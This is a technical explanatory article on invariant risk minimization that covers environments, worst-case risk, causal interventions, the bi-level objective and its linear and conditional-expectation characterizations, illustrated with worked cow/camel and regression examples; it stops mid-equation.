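# Invariant risk minimization: the bi-level objective and its causal motivation

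## Data from several environments and the worst case among them

Invariant risk minimization is a machine learning principle for training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on sources absent from the training data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* because predictors commonly learn every correlation in their training data, including those that hold only where the data were collected. Their method looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal for every source. The idea comes from the study of causation, where Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, had already used stability across experimental conditions to find the causes of a variable.

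In ordinary prediction from examples, each example pairs an input X, such as the pixels of a photograph, with a target Y, such as the word "cow" or a number. A predictor f turns the input into a guess f(X), and a loss function measures how bad the guess is. For numerical targets, the usual loss is the squared difference between the guess and the target. A predictor's risk is its expected loss under some distribution of examples. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimization, picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the examples at hand. Here, pooled training means empirical risk minimization on the merged data of several sources.

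Low average loss on old examples is a good guide to performance on new ones if both come from the same distribution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. New United Nations documents are in-distribution, but requests from the public use other words and looser sentences, so they are out-of-distribution and the usual guarantee no longer applies.

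### Cows, camels and shuffled data

The standard illustration is a photograph of a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave pictures of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but for cows by the sea its top labels were "water" and "beach" and did not include "cow". They then measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained at ten locations in the American Southwest had an error rate of 19% at those locations and 41% at new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double, so the scenery does not fully explain the gap.

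Models built since 2018 still have this problem. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, calls generalization to new camera locations a persistent difficulty. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 vision-language models from early 2025 on synthetic images with a misleading object or context. The models got between 23% and 51% right, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. However, the test included only cases that at least one of three strong models had got wrong. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the objects that newer models wrongly report in images to the same tendency to infer an object from its usual background.

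Arjovsky and colleagues use a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so a network can get nearly all of its training pictures right by looking at the colour of the ground. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, with as many camels as cows in each. In the first country's pictures, 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels on sand, and in the second country's, both figures are 90%. The rule "green means cow" is then right 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. In an equal mixture of the two collections it is right 85% of the time, and the mixture alone doesn't show that the rule's accuracy differs between the countries. If the best available rule based on the animal's shape were right 75% of the time in both countries, training on the pooled pictures would favour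 the colour rule. In a third country where 90% of cows stand on sand and 90% of camels on grass, the colour rule would be right 10% of the time and the shape rule still 75%.

The difference between the two figures, 80 and 90, is evidence that the link between grass and cows is not dependable, and shuffling the collections together destroys that evidence. Shuffling is routine because it makes training and test data alike. The best-known case is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have long used to try out their methods. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed its history. The original training digits came from 2,000 employees of the US Census Bureau, and the much harder test digits came from 500 high school students. The makers of MNIST put half of the students in a new training set and half in a new test set, then filled up both sets with digits from the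 employees. This gave them a fair test of in-distribution prediction, but it removed the contrast between employees and students, which researchers could have used to learn what is stable across writers.

### Environments, risk and worst-case risk

Invariant risk minimization therefore starts from data that nobody has shuffled. An environment is one condition under which somebody measures the inputs and the target: a country, a hospital, a camera, a year, an experimental treatment. Each environment e has its own joint distribution of X and Y, and so each predictor has a separate risk in each environment,

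R_e(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with the expectation taken in environment e.

There are data for the training environments only. The predictor has to work in a larger set, all environments, which contains the training environments and also conditions that nobody has observed. Arjovsky and colleagues mean this broadly, and include as a hypothetical case an environment in which someone switches off the Sun. Their goal is a predictor with a low worst-case risk, which they call out-of-distribution risk:

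R_OOD(f) = the maximum of R_e(f) over all environments e.

The maximum risk over environments is used instead of the average because a predictor can have a respectable average and still be useless in some environments. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large pretrained model of biological images, on 546 camera traps without adapting it to any of them. Accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. Across twenty cameras that the paper lists individually, mean accuracy is 75.8%, with a high of 97.7% and a low of 55.8%.

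Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, object that minimizing the maximum risk across environments produces overly cautious predictors, shaped by environments that will probably never occur. They treat environments as random draws from some distribution and minimize the level that the risk stays below with a chosen probability, say 90%. Setting the probability to 1 in effect recovers the worst case. The proposal is sensible where there are many environments, as with cameras, but two or three training environments give little idea of the distribution they came from.

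Eastwood and colleagues also stress that, whatever the criterion, data from a few environments cannot determine the worst case over a larger set unless there are limits on how environments may differ. If a new environment may relabel every cow as a camel, any predictor could fail there. Arjovsky and colleagues take their limits from the theory of causation.

### Structural equations and interventions

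A structural equation model has one assignment for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and some independent noise. The assignment is written with a left-pointing arrow rather than an equals sign because it runs only from causes to effect. For example, a thermometer is modeled as reading ← room temperature + noise. Heating the room raises the reading, but holding a match to the thermometer does not heat the room, so an assignment that computed the temperature from the reading would misdescribe what happens.

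An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the others unchanged. The match is an intervention on the reading. The altered assignments produce a new joint distribution of all the variables, which is a new environment. An intervention is valid as long as it does not change the expected value of the target given its direct causes, or causal parents (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021, *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*). Arjovsky and colleagues also require that the causes not form a loop and that the variance of the noise in the target stay within a finite range. Valid interventions may change the other variables in any way. The set of all environments consists of those that valid interventions can produce.

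### Example 1

The paper's Example 1 is the smallest model in which the trouble appears. It has two inputs, X1 and X2, and a numerical target Y:

- X1 ← Gaussian noise with variance s
- Y ← X1 + Gaussian noise with variance s
- X2 ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

All the noise terms are independent and have mean zero. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. The set of all environments is far larger and includes every replacement of the assignments for X1 and X2, and every variance of the noise in Y up to some finite maximum.

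Least-squares regression finds the linear rule with the lowest expected squared error. Running it separately in each environment with each choice of inputs gives the following coefficients.

| Inputs | Coefficients | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 alone | 2s/(2s + 1) | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 | 40/41 ≈ 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/(s + 1) and s/(s + 1) | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 |

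With a single input, the coefficient is the covariance of the input with Y, divided by the variance of the input. For X1 both quantities equal s, so s cancels. For X2 the covariance is the variance of Y, which is 2s, and the variance of X2 is 2s + 1. With both inputs, the regression combines two estimates of Y: X1, which misses Y by noise of variance s, and X2, which misses it by noise of variance 1. The best weights are inversely proportional to those variances, hence in the ratio 1 to s. (The formulas in the paper are the same, except that they show σ(e) where the variance, σ²(e), belongs.)

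Only the coefficient from regressing on X1 alone stays fixed. The others change slightly with s. For X2 alone the difference is 0.023, which sampling error could hide in a data set of a few hundred examples per environment. Constancy by itself is not enough, because the null predictor, which always outputs zero, is equally constant, but its risk is the whole variance of Y, 20 in one environment and 40 in the other.

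### What pooled training does

Consider any linear rule aX1 + bX2. Substituting the assignments into its error and adding up the variances gives its risk in an environment with parameter s:

s(1 − a − b)² + s(1 − b)² + b².

For fixed a and b, this risk is linear in s, so its average over s = 10 and s = 20 equals the risk at s = 15. Pooled training on equal amounts of data from the two environments therefore gives the regression for s = 15, with coefficients 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2.

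This rule performs very well in the training environments. Its risk is (s + 225)/256, which is about 0.92 for s = 10 and 0.96 for s = 20, while the stable rule Y = X1 has risks of 10 and 20. Anyone who compared the two on held-out data from the same environments would reject the stable rule.

If an intervention holds X2 at one million, the pooled rule adds 15/16 of a million to every prediction while Y still varies around zero, so its risk is about 8.8 × 10¹¹. The rule Y = X1 does not use X2, and its risk is still 10 or 20. A milder intervention also reverses the ranking: with X2 held at zero and s = 10, the pooled rule has a risk of 18.8 and Y = X1 has a risk of 10. Because an intervention can set X2 to any value, every linear rule that gives X2 nonzero weight has infinite worst-case risk. Interventions on X1 rule out every coefficient on X1 other than 1 in the same way. That leaves Y =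 X1, whose worst-case risk is the largest noise variance of Y in any allowed environment.

The result depends heavily on interventions of this kind. If s changes but the assignment for X2 does not, the pooled rule has a lower risk than Y = X1 whenever s is above 15/17 (about 0.88). Someone confident that X2 will keep tracking Y has a good reason to use the pooled rule.

Aubin and colleagues ran a ten-dimensional version of the example, with five causes, five effects and three training environments. For the test, they shuffled the effects among the examples so that they no longer carried information about the target. In the environment with the least noise, a model trained on the pooled data had a mean squared error of 1.62, against 0.05 for a model trained on shuffled effects. The gap was proportionally smaller in the two noisier environments, where even the best rule makes large errors.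 There the pooled model had errors of 14.25 and 24.22, against 11.27 and 19.93 for the model trained on shuffled effects.

### Minimizing the worst training risk

If the aim is a low maximum risk over all environments, it seems natural to minimize the maximum risk over the training environments, which is called robust learning. Its general form minimizes the largest value of R_e(f) − r_e, where the baseline r_e, a constant for each environment, keeps a noisy environment from dominating the result.

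In Example 1, with the baselines at zero, the environment with s = 20 always has the larger risk, so robust learning returns the regression for that environment, with a coefficient of 20/21 on X2. Setting each baseline to the variance of Y, an established choice, makes the environment with s = 10 the worst case, and the coefficient becomes 10/11. Both rules depend on X2 about as much as the pooled rule does, and they fail as badly when X2 is held at one million.

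Proposition 2 in the paper generalizes this result. Under standard differentiability and regularity conditions, the robust solution is a stationary point of a weighted sum of the training risks, where the gradient of the sum is zero, for some choice of non-negative weights. The proof rewrites the problem as minimizing a number M subject to R_e(f) − r_e ≤ M in every training environment. At the solution, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives each constraint a weight, and the weighted gradients of the constraints with respect to f add up to zero. The baselines are constants with zero gradient, so they affect the solution only through the weights.

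Robust learning is thus pooled training with a different mixture of the same data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) states that the largest risk over all weighted mixtures of the training environments equals the largest risk over the environments themselves. Protection against the worst training environment therefore extends to every mixture of the training environments, but is not guaranteed beyond them. In Example 1, a mixture corresponds to a value of s between 10 and 20, which puts the coefficient on X2 between 10/11 and 20/21, so no weighting brings it to zero.

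Another familiar technique looks for features with the same distribution in every environment. It fails on this example for a different reason. It would reject X1, the one input worth keeping, because the variance of X1 is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

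## The objective: one classifier that is optimal in every environment

Of the three regressions in Example 1, only the one on X1 alone is the same in both training environments. Invariant risk minimization requires this kind of stability. Arjovsky and colleagues build the predictor from a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. They use the word "classifier" for regression too. The predictor is the composition w ∘ Φ, which maps an input x to w(Φ(x)).

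### Definition 3 and the bi-level problem

According to the paper's Definition 3, a representation Φ elicits an invariant predictor w ∘ Φ across a set of environments if there is a classifier w that is optimal for all of them simultaneously:

w ∈ argmin over w̄ of R_e(w̄ ∘ Φ), for every environment e in the set.

Here w̄ ranges over all the classifiers that could take the place of w, and the argmin is the set of those with the lowest risk in environment e. The learning problem looks for the best predictor of this kind:

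minimize over Φ and w: the sum of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments

subject to: w ∈ argmin over w̄ of R_e(w̄ ∘ Φ), for every training environment e.

A pair (Φ, w) is feasible if it satisfies the constraint in every training environment. The problem is bi-level because its constraint contains a further minimization for each environment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) interprets the problem as selecting the invariant predictor with the lowest summed risk.

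The outer minimization is over Φ, which determines what information to keep, and w, which determines how to use it. Earlier methods based on invariance were limited to selecting a subset of the measured variables. Arjovsky objects that this makes little sense for images, since a cow appears at different pixels in different photographs, so Φ must be able to compute new features from all the pixels.

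Each inner minimization holds Φ fixed and compares w with every other classifier on the same features, using one environment's distribution. In Example 1, the rule Y = X1 has a far higher training risk than the pooled rule, but it is still optimal in every environment with Φ(x) = x1, because no other function of X1 has lower risk.

The same classifier w must be optimal in every training environment because the predictor will later be used in environments where there are no data for fitting a new w. If the best classifier on some features changes from one training environment to the next, the relation between those features and the target is not stable, and there is no reason to expect it to hold in a new environment.

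### Shared, separate and simultaneously optimal classifiers

The example of cows and camels from two countries shows how the constraint differs from ordinary fitting. Suppose Φ keeps one two-valued feature, either the ground's colour or the animal's shape, and w assigns a probability of "cow" to each value. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability w assigns to the correct label. The table shows the probability that each country's best w assigns to the correct label, and the lowest summed risk that a single w can reach.

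| Feature in Φ | Best w, first country | Best w, second country | Feasible | Lowest summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant) | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | 1.386 |
| Shape | 0.75 | 0.75 | yes | 1.125 |
| Colour | 0.80 | 0.90 | no | 0.845 |

Fitting one shared w to the summed loss gives the colour feature a probability of 0.85. This is optimal in neither country, since each country's own best probability would lower its risk by about 0.01. Pooled training still uses colour because it has by far the lowest summed risk, but the constraint rules out this solution, however small the shortfall. As *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) points out, the inner problem is not the minimization of one aggregated loss.

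The test works here because cross-entropy scores probabilities. If the loss only counted wrong labels, "green means cow" would be the best colour rule in both countries, so colour would be feasible.

Fitting a separate w in each country lowers the summed risk further, to 0.825, but it produces two classifiers and no way to choose between them in a third country. Both classifiers are badly wrong in a country where most cows stand on sand.

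*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless starts with a separate classifier for each environment. The average of the classifiers' scores is used for every prediction. Training adjusts each environment's classifier in turn to lower the risk of the average in that environment, and an equilibrium is a state in which no such adjustment helps. Ahuja and colleagues proved that the averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, as long as sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Suppose there are m environments and some classifier w′ has a lower risk than the average in one of them. Replacing that environment's classifier with m·w′ minus the sum of the others turns the average into w′, so the earlier state was not an equilibrium.

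With colour as the only feature, the process never converges. Each adjustment for the first country brings the average to the score for 0.8, and each adjustment for the second brings it back to the score for 0.9, so the two classifiers keep moving further apart.

### Constant representations

A representation that carries no information, such as Φ(x) = 0 for every x, can satisfy the constraint. The classifier then receives the same feature for every example, so it makes the same prediction for all of them. Under squared loss, the best fixed prediction in an environment is the mean of Y there. If w may be any function, the constant representation is therefore feasible only if the mean of Y is the same in all training environments. It is feasible in the table because half of the animals in each country are cows, but it would not be if cows made up 30% of the animals in one country.

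When the mean of Y differs between environments, there may be no feasible pair. Suppose the inputs are independent of Y within each environment and have the same distribution in both, while Y averages 0 in the first and 1 in the second. For any Φ, the best prediction is then 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so the problem has no solution.

The result is different if w must be linear without an intercept. Such a classifier multiplies the feature by a coefficient, so when the feature is always zero, every classifier predicts zero. All of them are therefore optimal, and the null predictor is feasible whatever the means of Y are. If Y averages 5 in one environment and 7 in another, predicting 0 is a poor choice in both, but no such classifier can do better on this representation.

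Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the null predictor is not truly invariant when the mean of Y is not zero, and they rely on minimizing the summed risk to discard it. That works if some other feasible predictor has a lower summed risk. If the null predictor is the only feasible one, the outer minimization returns it.

Minimizing the summed risk alone is no better, because without the constraint, splitting the predictor into w and Φ does not change the solution and the problem reduces to pooled training. In the table, the constraint rules out colour, and shape then has a lower summed risk than the constant.

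### An invertible map can move between w and Φ

The division into w and Φ is not unique. If Ψ is an invertible map on the features, then

w ∘ Φ = (w ∘ Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ ∘ Φ).

In Example 1, Φ(x) = x1 with w = 1 gives the same predictor as Φ(x) = 1000·x1 with w = 1/1000. If the allowed classifiers include the rescaled ones, the same predictions are possible with either set of features, so either both pairs are feasible or neither is. The objective can therefore determine a predictor but not a unique set of features. Arjovsky and colleagues use this freedom to fix a linear w in advance, for instance at 1, and search over Φ alone.

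Shrinking an unstable feature therefore does not remove it. In Example 1, with Φ(x) = (x1, c·x2) and c = 0.001, the best linear classifier has coefficients of about 0.09 and 909 in the environment with s = 10, and about 0.05 and 952 in the one with s = 20. The large second coefficient undoes the shrinkage, so the optimal classifier still differs between the environments. The same is true for every nonzero c. When c = 0, Φ discards x2, and w = (1, 0) is optimal in both environments.

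### Feasibility depends on the allowed functions

As the constant representation showed, whether a pair is feasible can depend on the class of classifiers. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja and colleagues therefore define the problem with explicit classes for w and Φ, and note that the set of invariant predictors depends on both classes.

The class of functions allowed for Φ limits which predictors the method can find. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that changes between environments. X determines Y completely, but the best linear coefficient on X is zero in every environment because positive and negative values of X cancel, so the only invariant linear predictor is the null predictor. If Φ can be nonlinear, Φ(x) = x² with w = 1 predicts Y without error.

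A larger class for w means that each inner minimization compares w with more alternatives. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) proved in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that for squared and logistic loss, every predictor that is invariant with unrestricted w is also invariant with linear w. If multiplying the output of an invariant predictor w ∘ Φ by some constant c lowered its risk in one environment, w would not be optimal there, because the unrestricted class also contains c·w. No multiple can therefore have a lower risk, so the predictor is invariant with linear w when its own output is the single feature and the multiplier is 1. Linear classifiers on more features allow exactly the same predictors as a single multiplier.

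The reverse does not hold, as Kamath and colleagues showed with a two-bit example. The target Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 agrees with Y 90% of the time in every environment, while X2 agrees with it 80% of the time in the first training environment and 75% in the second. With unrestricted w, the only invariant predictors are the null predictor and 0.8·X1. Restricting w to a single multiplier admits others, including one that outputs 0.956 when both inputs are 1 and 0.294 when X1 is 1 and X2 is −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. No multiple of this predictor has a lower squared error in either environment. But an unrestricted w could change the two outputs separately, and the best values are 0.946 and 0.385 in the first environment and 0.929 and 0.5 in the second. The predictor is therefore not invariant when w is unrestricted.

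In the linear version of the problem, minimizing the summed risk wrongly selects the extra predictor over 0.8·X1. Measured by half the mean squared error, the extra predictor has risks of 0.15 and 0.17 in the two training environments, while 0.8·X1 has a risk of 0.18 in both. In an environment where X2 agrees with Y only 10% of the time, the extra predictor's risk is 0.38, compared with 0.18 for 0.8·X1 and 0.28 for pooled training. A restriction on w that looks like a technical convenience can therefore make the method worse than unconstrained pooled training.

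Kamath and colleagues also found a gap in the definition itself. If a feature determines the label perfectly, logistic loss keeps falling as the classifier's scores grow, so no classifier attains the minimum. Read literally, Definition 3 would exclude the perfect feature. They fix this by requiring that, for every ε > 0, a single w comes within ε of the lowest possible risk in every environment.

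### Theorem 4: when a linear predictor is invariant

For linear functions, there is an exact test that does not involve w or Φ. If the input x has d coordinates, the representation is a p × d matrix Φ, the classifier is a vector w with p entries, and the whole predictor is the vector v = Φᵀw, whose output for x is vᵀx. Let ∇R_e(v) be the gradient at v of the risk in environment e.

Theorem 4 in the paper assumes that every risk is convex and differentiable as a function of v. It then states that v can be decomposed as Φᵀw, with w optimal on Φ in every environment, if and only if

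vᵀ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every environment e.

Geometrically, v must be orthogonal to the gradient of the risk at v in each environment. The left side is also the slope of the risk at t = 1 when v is multiplied by a number t. The condition is therefore the same as the test with a single multiplier, which requires that no rescaling of v lowers the risk in any environment.

One direction of the proof starts from a decomposition v = Φᵀw in which w is optimal in every environment. At an optimum, the derivative of R_e(Φᵀw) with respect to w is zero. By the chain rule, this derivative is Φ∇R_e(v). Multiplying it on the left by wᵀ gives wᵀΦ∇R_e(v) = vᵀ∇R_e(v) = 0.

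Conversely, suppose that v is orthogonal to all of the gradients. Choose a matrix Φ whose nullspace (the set of vectors it sends to zero) contains every gradient and is orthogonal to v. The single-row matrix vᵀ is one example. The vectors of the form Φᵀw are exactly those orthogonal to the nullspace, so v = Φᵀw for some w. Since the gradients lie in the nullspace, Φ∇R_e(v) = 0, so the derivative with respect to w is zero in every environment. By convexity, w therefore minimizes the risk in every environment, which completes the proof.

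By the same theorem, only matrices chosen this way work for a given v. They can differ in rank, the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. A single row is always enough to express an invariant predictor, but higher ranks matter for the theorem about unseen environments.

Pooled training imposes a weaker condition, that the gradients sum to zero across environments. For the pooled rule in Example 1, vᵀ∇R_e(v) is about 0.59 in the environment with s = 10 and −0.59 in the one with s = 20. Multiplying the rule by 0.985 would lower the risk in the first environment, and multiplying it by 1.008 would lower the risk in the second. The two values cancel because the pooled rule minimizes the summed risk, but the rule is not invariant because neither value is zero.

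### The feasible set of Example 1

Under squared loss, the condition in each environment becomes

vᵀE[XXᵀ]v = vᵀE[XY].

This is a quadratic equation in v, and its solutions form an ellipsoid through the origin if no input coordinate is an exact linear combination of the others. On each line through the origin, the ellipsoid marks the point with the lowest risk. A predictor is invariant if it lies on every environment's ellipsoid.

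With two inputs, the ellipsoids are ellipses in the plane. Write v = (a, b), with a the coefficient on X1 and b the coefficient on X2. Replacing (a, b) with (ta, tb) in the risk, s(1 − a − b)² + s(1 − b)² + b², differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives, after division by 2,

s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

For a single environment, a curve of predictors satisfies the constraint. With s = 10, the curve passes through the null predictor (0, 0), the regression on X1 alone (1, 0), the regression on X2 alone (0, 20/21) and the regression on both inputs (1/11, 10/11). The last has the lowest risk of any linear predictor in that environment, so the objective gives the same solution as ordinary least squares.

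The second environment changes this. Subtracting the equation for s = 10 from the one for s = 20 leaves

10(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) = 0.

The bracket must be zero, and substituting this into either equation gives b² = 0. With b = 0, the bracket reduces to a² − a = 0, so a is 0 or 1, and only (0, 0) and (1, 0) are feasible. The summed risk is 20 + 40 = 60 for the null predictor and 10 + 20 = 30 for Y = X1, so the objective selects Y = X1, which pooled training and robust learning did not select from the same two environments.

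The gradients at (1, 0) show why Φ has to drop X2. They are (0, −20) and (0, −40), so increasing b would lower the risk in both environments. The theorem requires Φ to map these gradients to zero, which means the representation contains only X1 and the classifier cannot increase b.

If the distributions are known exactly, any two different values of s lead to the same two solutions as 10 and 20, even values as close as 10 and 10.1. The two ellipses touch at (1, 0) without crossing, and they stay close together nearby. At b = 0.1, their values of a differ by less than 0.001. When the covariances are estimated from samples, a small error can therefore separate the curves near (1, 0) and leave no useful predictor on both.

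Kamath and colleagues demonstrated this fragility with three two-bit environments in which a single multiplier w recovers the right predictor. When they changed the probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error, solving the exact problem gave the null predictor. They expect the feasible set to be empty on most real samples when w is unrestricted and the inputs take only a few values. They suggest allowing each environment's risk to exceed its minimum by a small amount ε, but leave open how to do this in practice for nonlinear classifiers.

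Optimization is difficult even when the distributions are known exactly, because changing Φ changes all the inner problems, whose solutions must still coincide. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) proves that bi-level problems with polynomial functions are in general harder than problems in NP. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any subset of variables gives the same nonzero linear regression in two environments. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a gradient penalty. They fixed w at 1 and added to the summed risk a multiple of the squared slope of each environment's risk with respect to w.

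## When a shared optimal classifier means equal conditional expectations

For squared loss and cross-entropy, Arjovsky and colleagues state that a representation elicits an invariant predictor exactly when inputs with the same features have the same average Y in every environment. This condition is equivalent to the constraint of the bi-level problem but does not involve a classifier. In the cows and camels example, shape meets it, but colour does not because green pictures show a cow more often in one country than in the other. The equivalence depends on the loss, the class of classifiers and how far the environments overlap.

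### The equivalence and its proof

Write m_e(h) = E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] for the average of Y in environment e among inputs with feature value h. The support of Φ(X) in an environment is, roughly, the set of feature values that occur there. If w may be any function and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the statement is:

A single w can be optimal on Φ in every environment if and only if m_e(h) = m_e′(h) for every pair of environments e and e′ and every h in both supports.

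For continuous features, conditional expectations have definite values only outside sets of probability zero, so the equality may fail on such a set.

Consider one environment first. Because w is unrestricted, its value at one h places no limit on its value at another, and the best value can be found for each h separately. Under squared loss,

E_e[(Y − w(h))² | Φ(X) = h] = Var_e(Y | Φ(X) = h) + (w(h) − m_e(h))².

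The variance does not depend on w, so the only optimal value is w(h) = m_e(h). For cross-entropy, let Y be 0 or 1, let q = w(h) be the predicted probability that Y = 1, and write m for m_e(h). The expected loss at h is −m ln q − (1 − m) ln(1 − q). Its derivative, (q − m)/(q(1 − q)), is negative for q < m and positive for q > m, so the only optimal value is again q = m.

Now suppose that one w is optimal in every environment. At any h in the supports of both e and e′, w(h) equals both m_e(h) and m_e′(h), so the two expectations are equal. Conversely, suppose that m_e(h) = m_e′(h) for every pair of environments and every h in both supports. Let w(h) be m_e(h) for any environment e whose support contains h, and any number if there is no such environment. The value of w(h) doesn't depend on which e we choose, so w is optimal in every environment.

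The argument also works if w outputs a score instead of a probability. For labels 1 and −1, Kamath and colleagues give the best score as ln((1 + m)/(1 − m)), where m is the conditional expectation of the label. This score strictly increases with m, so the best scores are equal exactly when the expectations are equal.

With three or more environments, the conditional expectations must match wherever the supports of any two environments overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues refer to the intersection of the supports, which a reader could take to mean the feature values that occur in all environments. Suppose a feature value h occurs in the first two environments but not the third, and the average of Y given h is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. No single value w(h) is optimal in both, but h lies outside the intersection of all three supports, so a condition on that intersection would miss the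 conflict. Kamath and colleagues state the condition for each pair of environments, which covers this case.

If the input takes only a few values, the equivalence reduces the search for invariant representations to a finite check. Kamath and colleagues carry it out for their two-bit example, in which X1 agrees with Y 90% of the time everywhere while the reliability of X2 varies. The four possible inputs form 15 non-empty groups, and Φ may give all the inputs in a group the same feature value. The average of Y is the same in every environment for only five groups:

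- the inputs with X1 = 1 (average 0.8) and those with X1 = −1 (average −0.8)
- the inputs on which X1 and X2 agree, and those on which they disagree (average 0)
- all four inputs together (average 0).

An invariant Φ has to divide the inputs into groups from this list, so it can keep X1, the product X1·X2, or nothing. The product depends on the unstable bit, but the best prediction from it is always zero. The three invariant representations therefore give only two invariant predictors, 0.8·X1 and the one that always predicts zero.

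### Other loss functions

The proof assumes only that the mean of Y is the unique prediction with the lowest expected loss, so the equivalence holds for every loss with this property. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) calls such losses strictly consistent for the mean. Its examples include squared loss, cross-entropy and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a predicted probability and an outcome coded as 0 or 1.

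Other losses lead to other conditions. The 0-1 loss counts wrong labels, so the best w(h) is the more likely class given h, and a shared optimal w exists as long as that class is the same in every environment. A feature value at which 51% of animals are cows in one country and 99% in another would meet this condition.

Under absolute loss, |Y − w(h)|, the best prediction is the median of Y given h. A small increase in the prediction raises the error for values of Y below it and lowers the error for values above it, and these effects balance when half of the probability lies on each side. Suppose that at some h, Y is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability in the first environment. If Y is 0, 1 or 11 with equal probability in the second, both medians are 1 but the means are 1 and 4, so the environments share a best prediction at h under absolute loss but not under squared loss. If Y is instead 0,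 0 or 3 in the second environment, both means are 1 but the medians are 1 and 0, so they share a best prediction under squared loss but not under absolute loss, and neither loss gives a stricter test than the other.

### Feature values that occur in only one environment

If a value of Φ(X) occurs in only one environment, there is no second conditional expectation to compare. If the supports of Φ(X) in different environments do not overlap at all, Φ satisfies the invariance condition regardless of how its relation to Y changes between them.

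Suppose the cameras in the two countries print different caption strips on their pictures, and Φ keeps both the colour of the ground and the strip. Each strip occurs in only one country, so w can use the probability 0.8 for green ground with the first strip and 0.9 for green ground with the second. This w is optimal in both countries. Its summed cross-entropy is 0.825, the same as for two separate classifiers, while shape has 1.125, so minimising the objective selects colour with the strip over shape. The training data do not determine what w predicts in a third country with a third kind of strip.

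If the full input always reveals its environment, the constraint has no effect. The representation Φ(x) = x is then feasible and gives the lowest possible summed risk, so the solution is the same as for pooled training with unrestricted functions.

In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest assuming a simple form for w, so that a relation found in separate regions can be expected to hold in the gap between them. Suppose that X lies between 0 and 1 in one environment, where Y = X, and between 2 and 3 in the other, where Y = 2X. If Φ and w are unrestricted, Φ(x) = x allows a single w to be optimal in both environments, because the supports are disjoint. If both are linear without an intercept, it does not, because the best coefficient for w is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. Restricting w alone would not rule out a shared optimum, because an unrestricted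 Φ could output x on the first interval and 2x on the second, making w = 1 optimal in both environments.

Weak overlap also causes problems for statistical tests of invariance. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, applied several tests to the true causes of Y, where every rejection is an error. One standard test, the generalised covariance measure, rejected the causes every time, although its nominal error rate was 5%. With weaker regularization, it still rejected them 13.3% of the time. Patel attributes the failure to interventions so strong that the inputs almost reveal the environment. This is hard to avoid, since strong interventions also make comparisons between environments informative.

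### Linear classifiers

When w is linear and the loss is squared error, the inner minimizations lead to the normal equations,

E_e[Φ(X)(Y − wᵀΦ(X))] = 0 for every environment e.

A linear classifier w is optimal only if the prediction error multiplied by each feature averages zero. An unrestricted w must meet a stronger condition, that the error averages zero at each feature value. As a result, when classifiers are restricted to be linear, having a shared optimal classifier and having equal conditional expectations are not equivalent, and neither implies the other.

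The earlier example Y = X², in which the variance of X changes between environments, shows that equal conditional expectations do not guarantee a useful linear classifier. With Φ(x) = x, the expectation of Y given X = x is x² in every environment, but the normal equation, w·E_e[X²] = E_e[X³] = 0, gives w = 0, which is the null predictor. If the classifier also has an intercept, the best intercept is the variance of X, which differs between environments, so Φ is not feasible.

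In the other direction, one linear w can be optimal everywhere although the conditional expectations differ. This happened in the two-bit example, where restricting w to a multiplier admitted an extra predictor that relies on the unstable bit. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, explain why. For a predictor with output o and squared loss, the unrestricted condition is

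E_e[Y | o] = o.

The right side is the same in every environment, so the left side must be too. With a single multiplier, the condition is only

E_e[oY] = E_e[o²],

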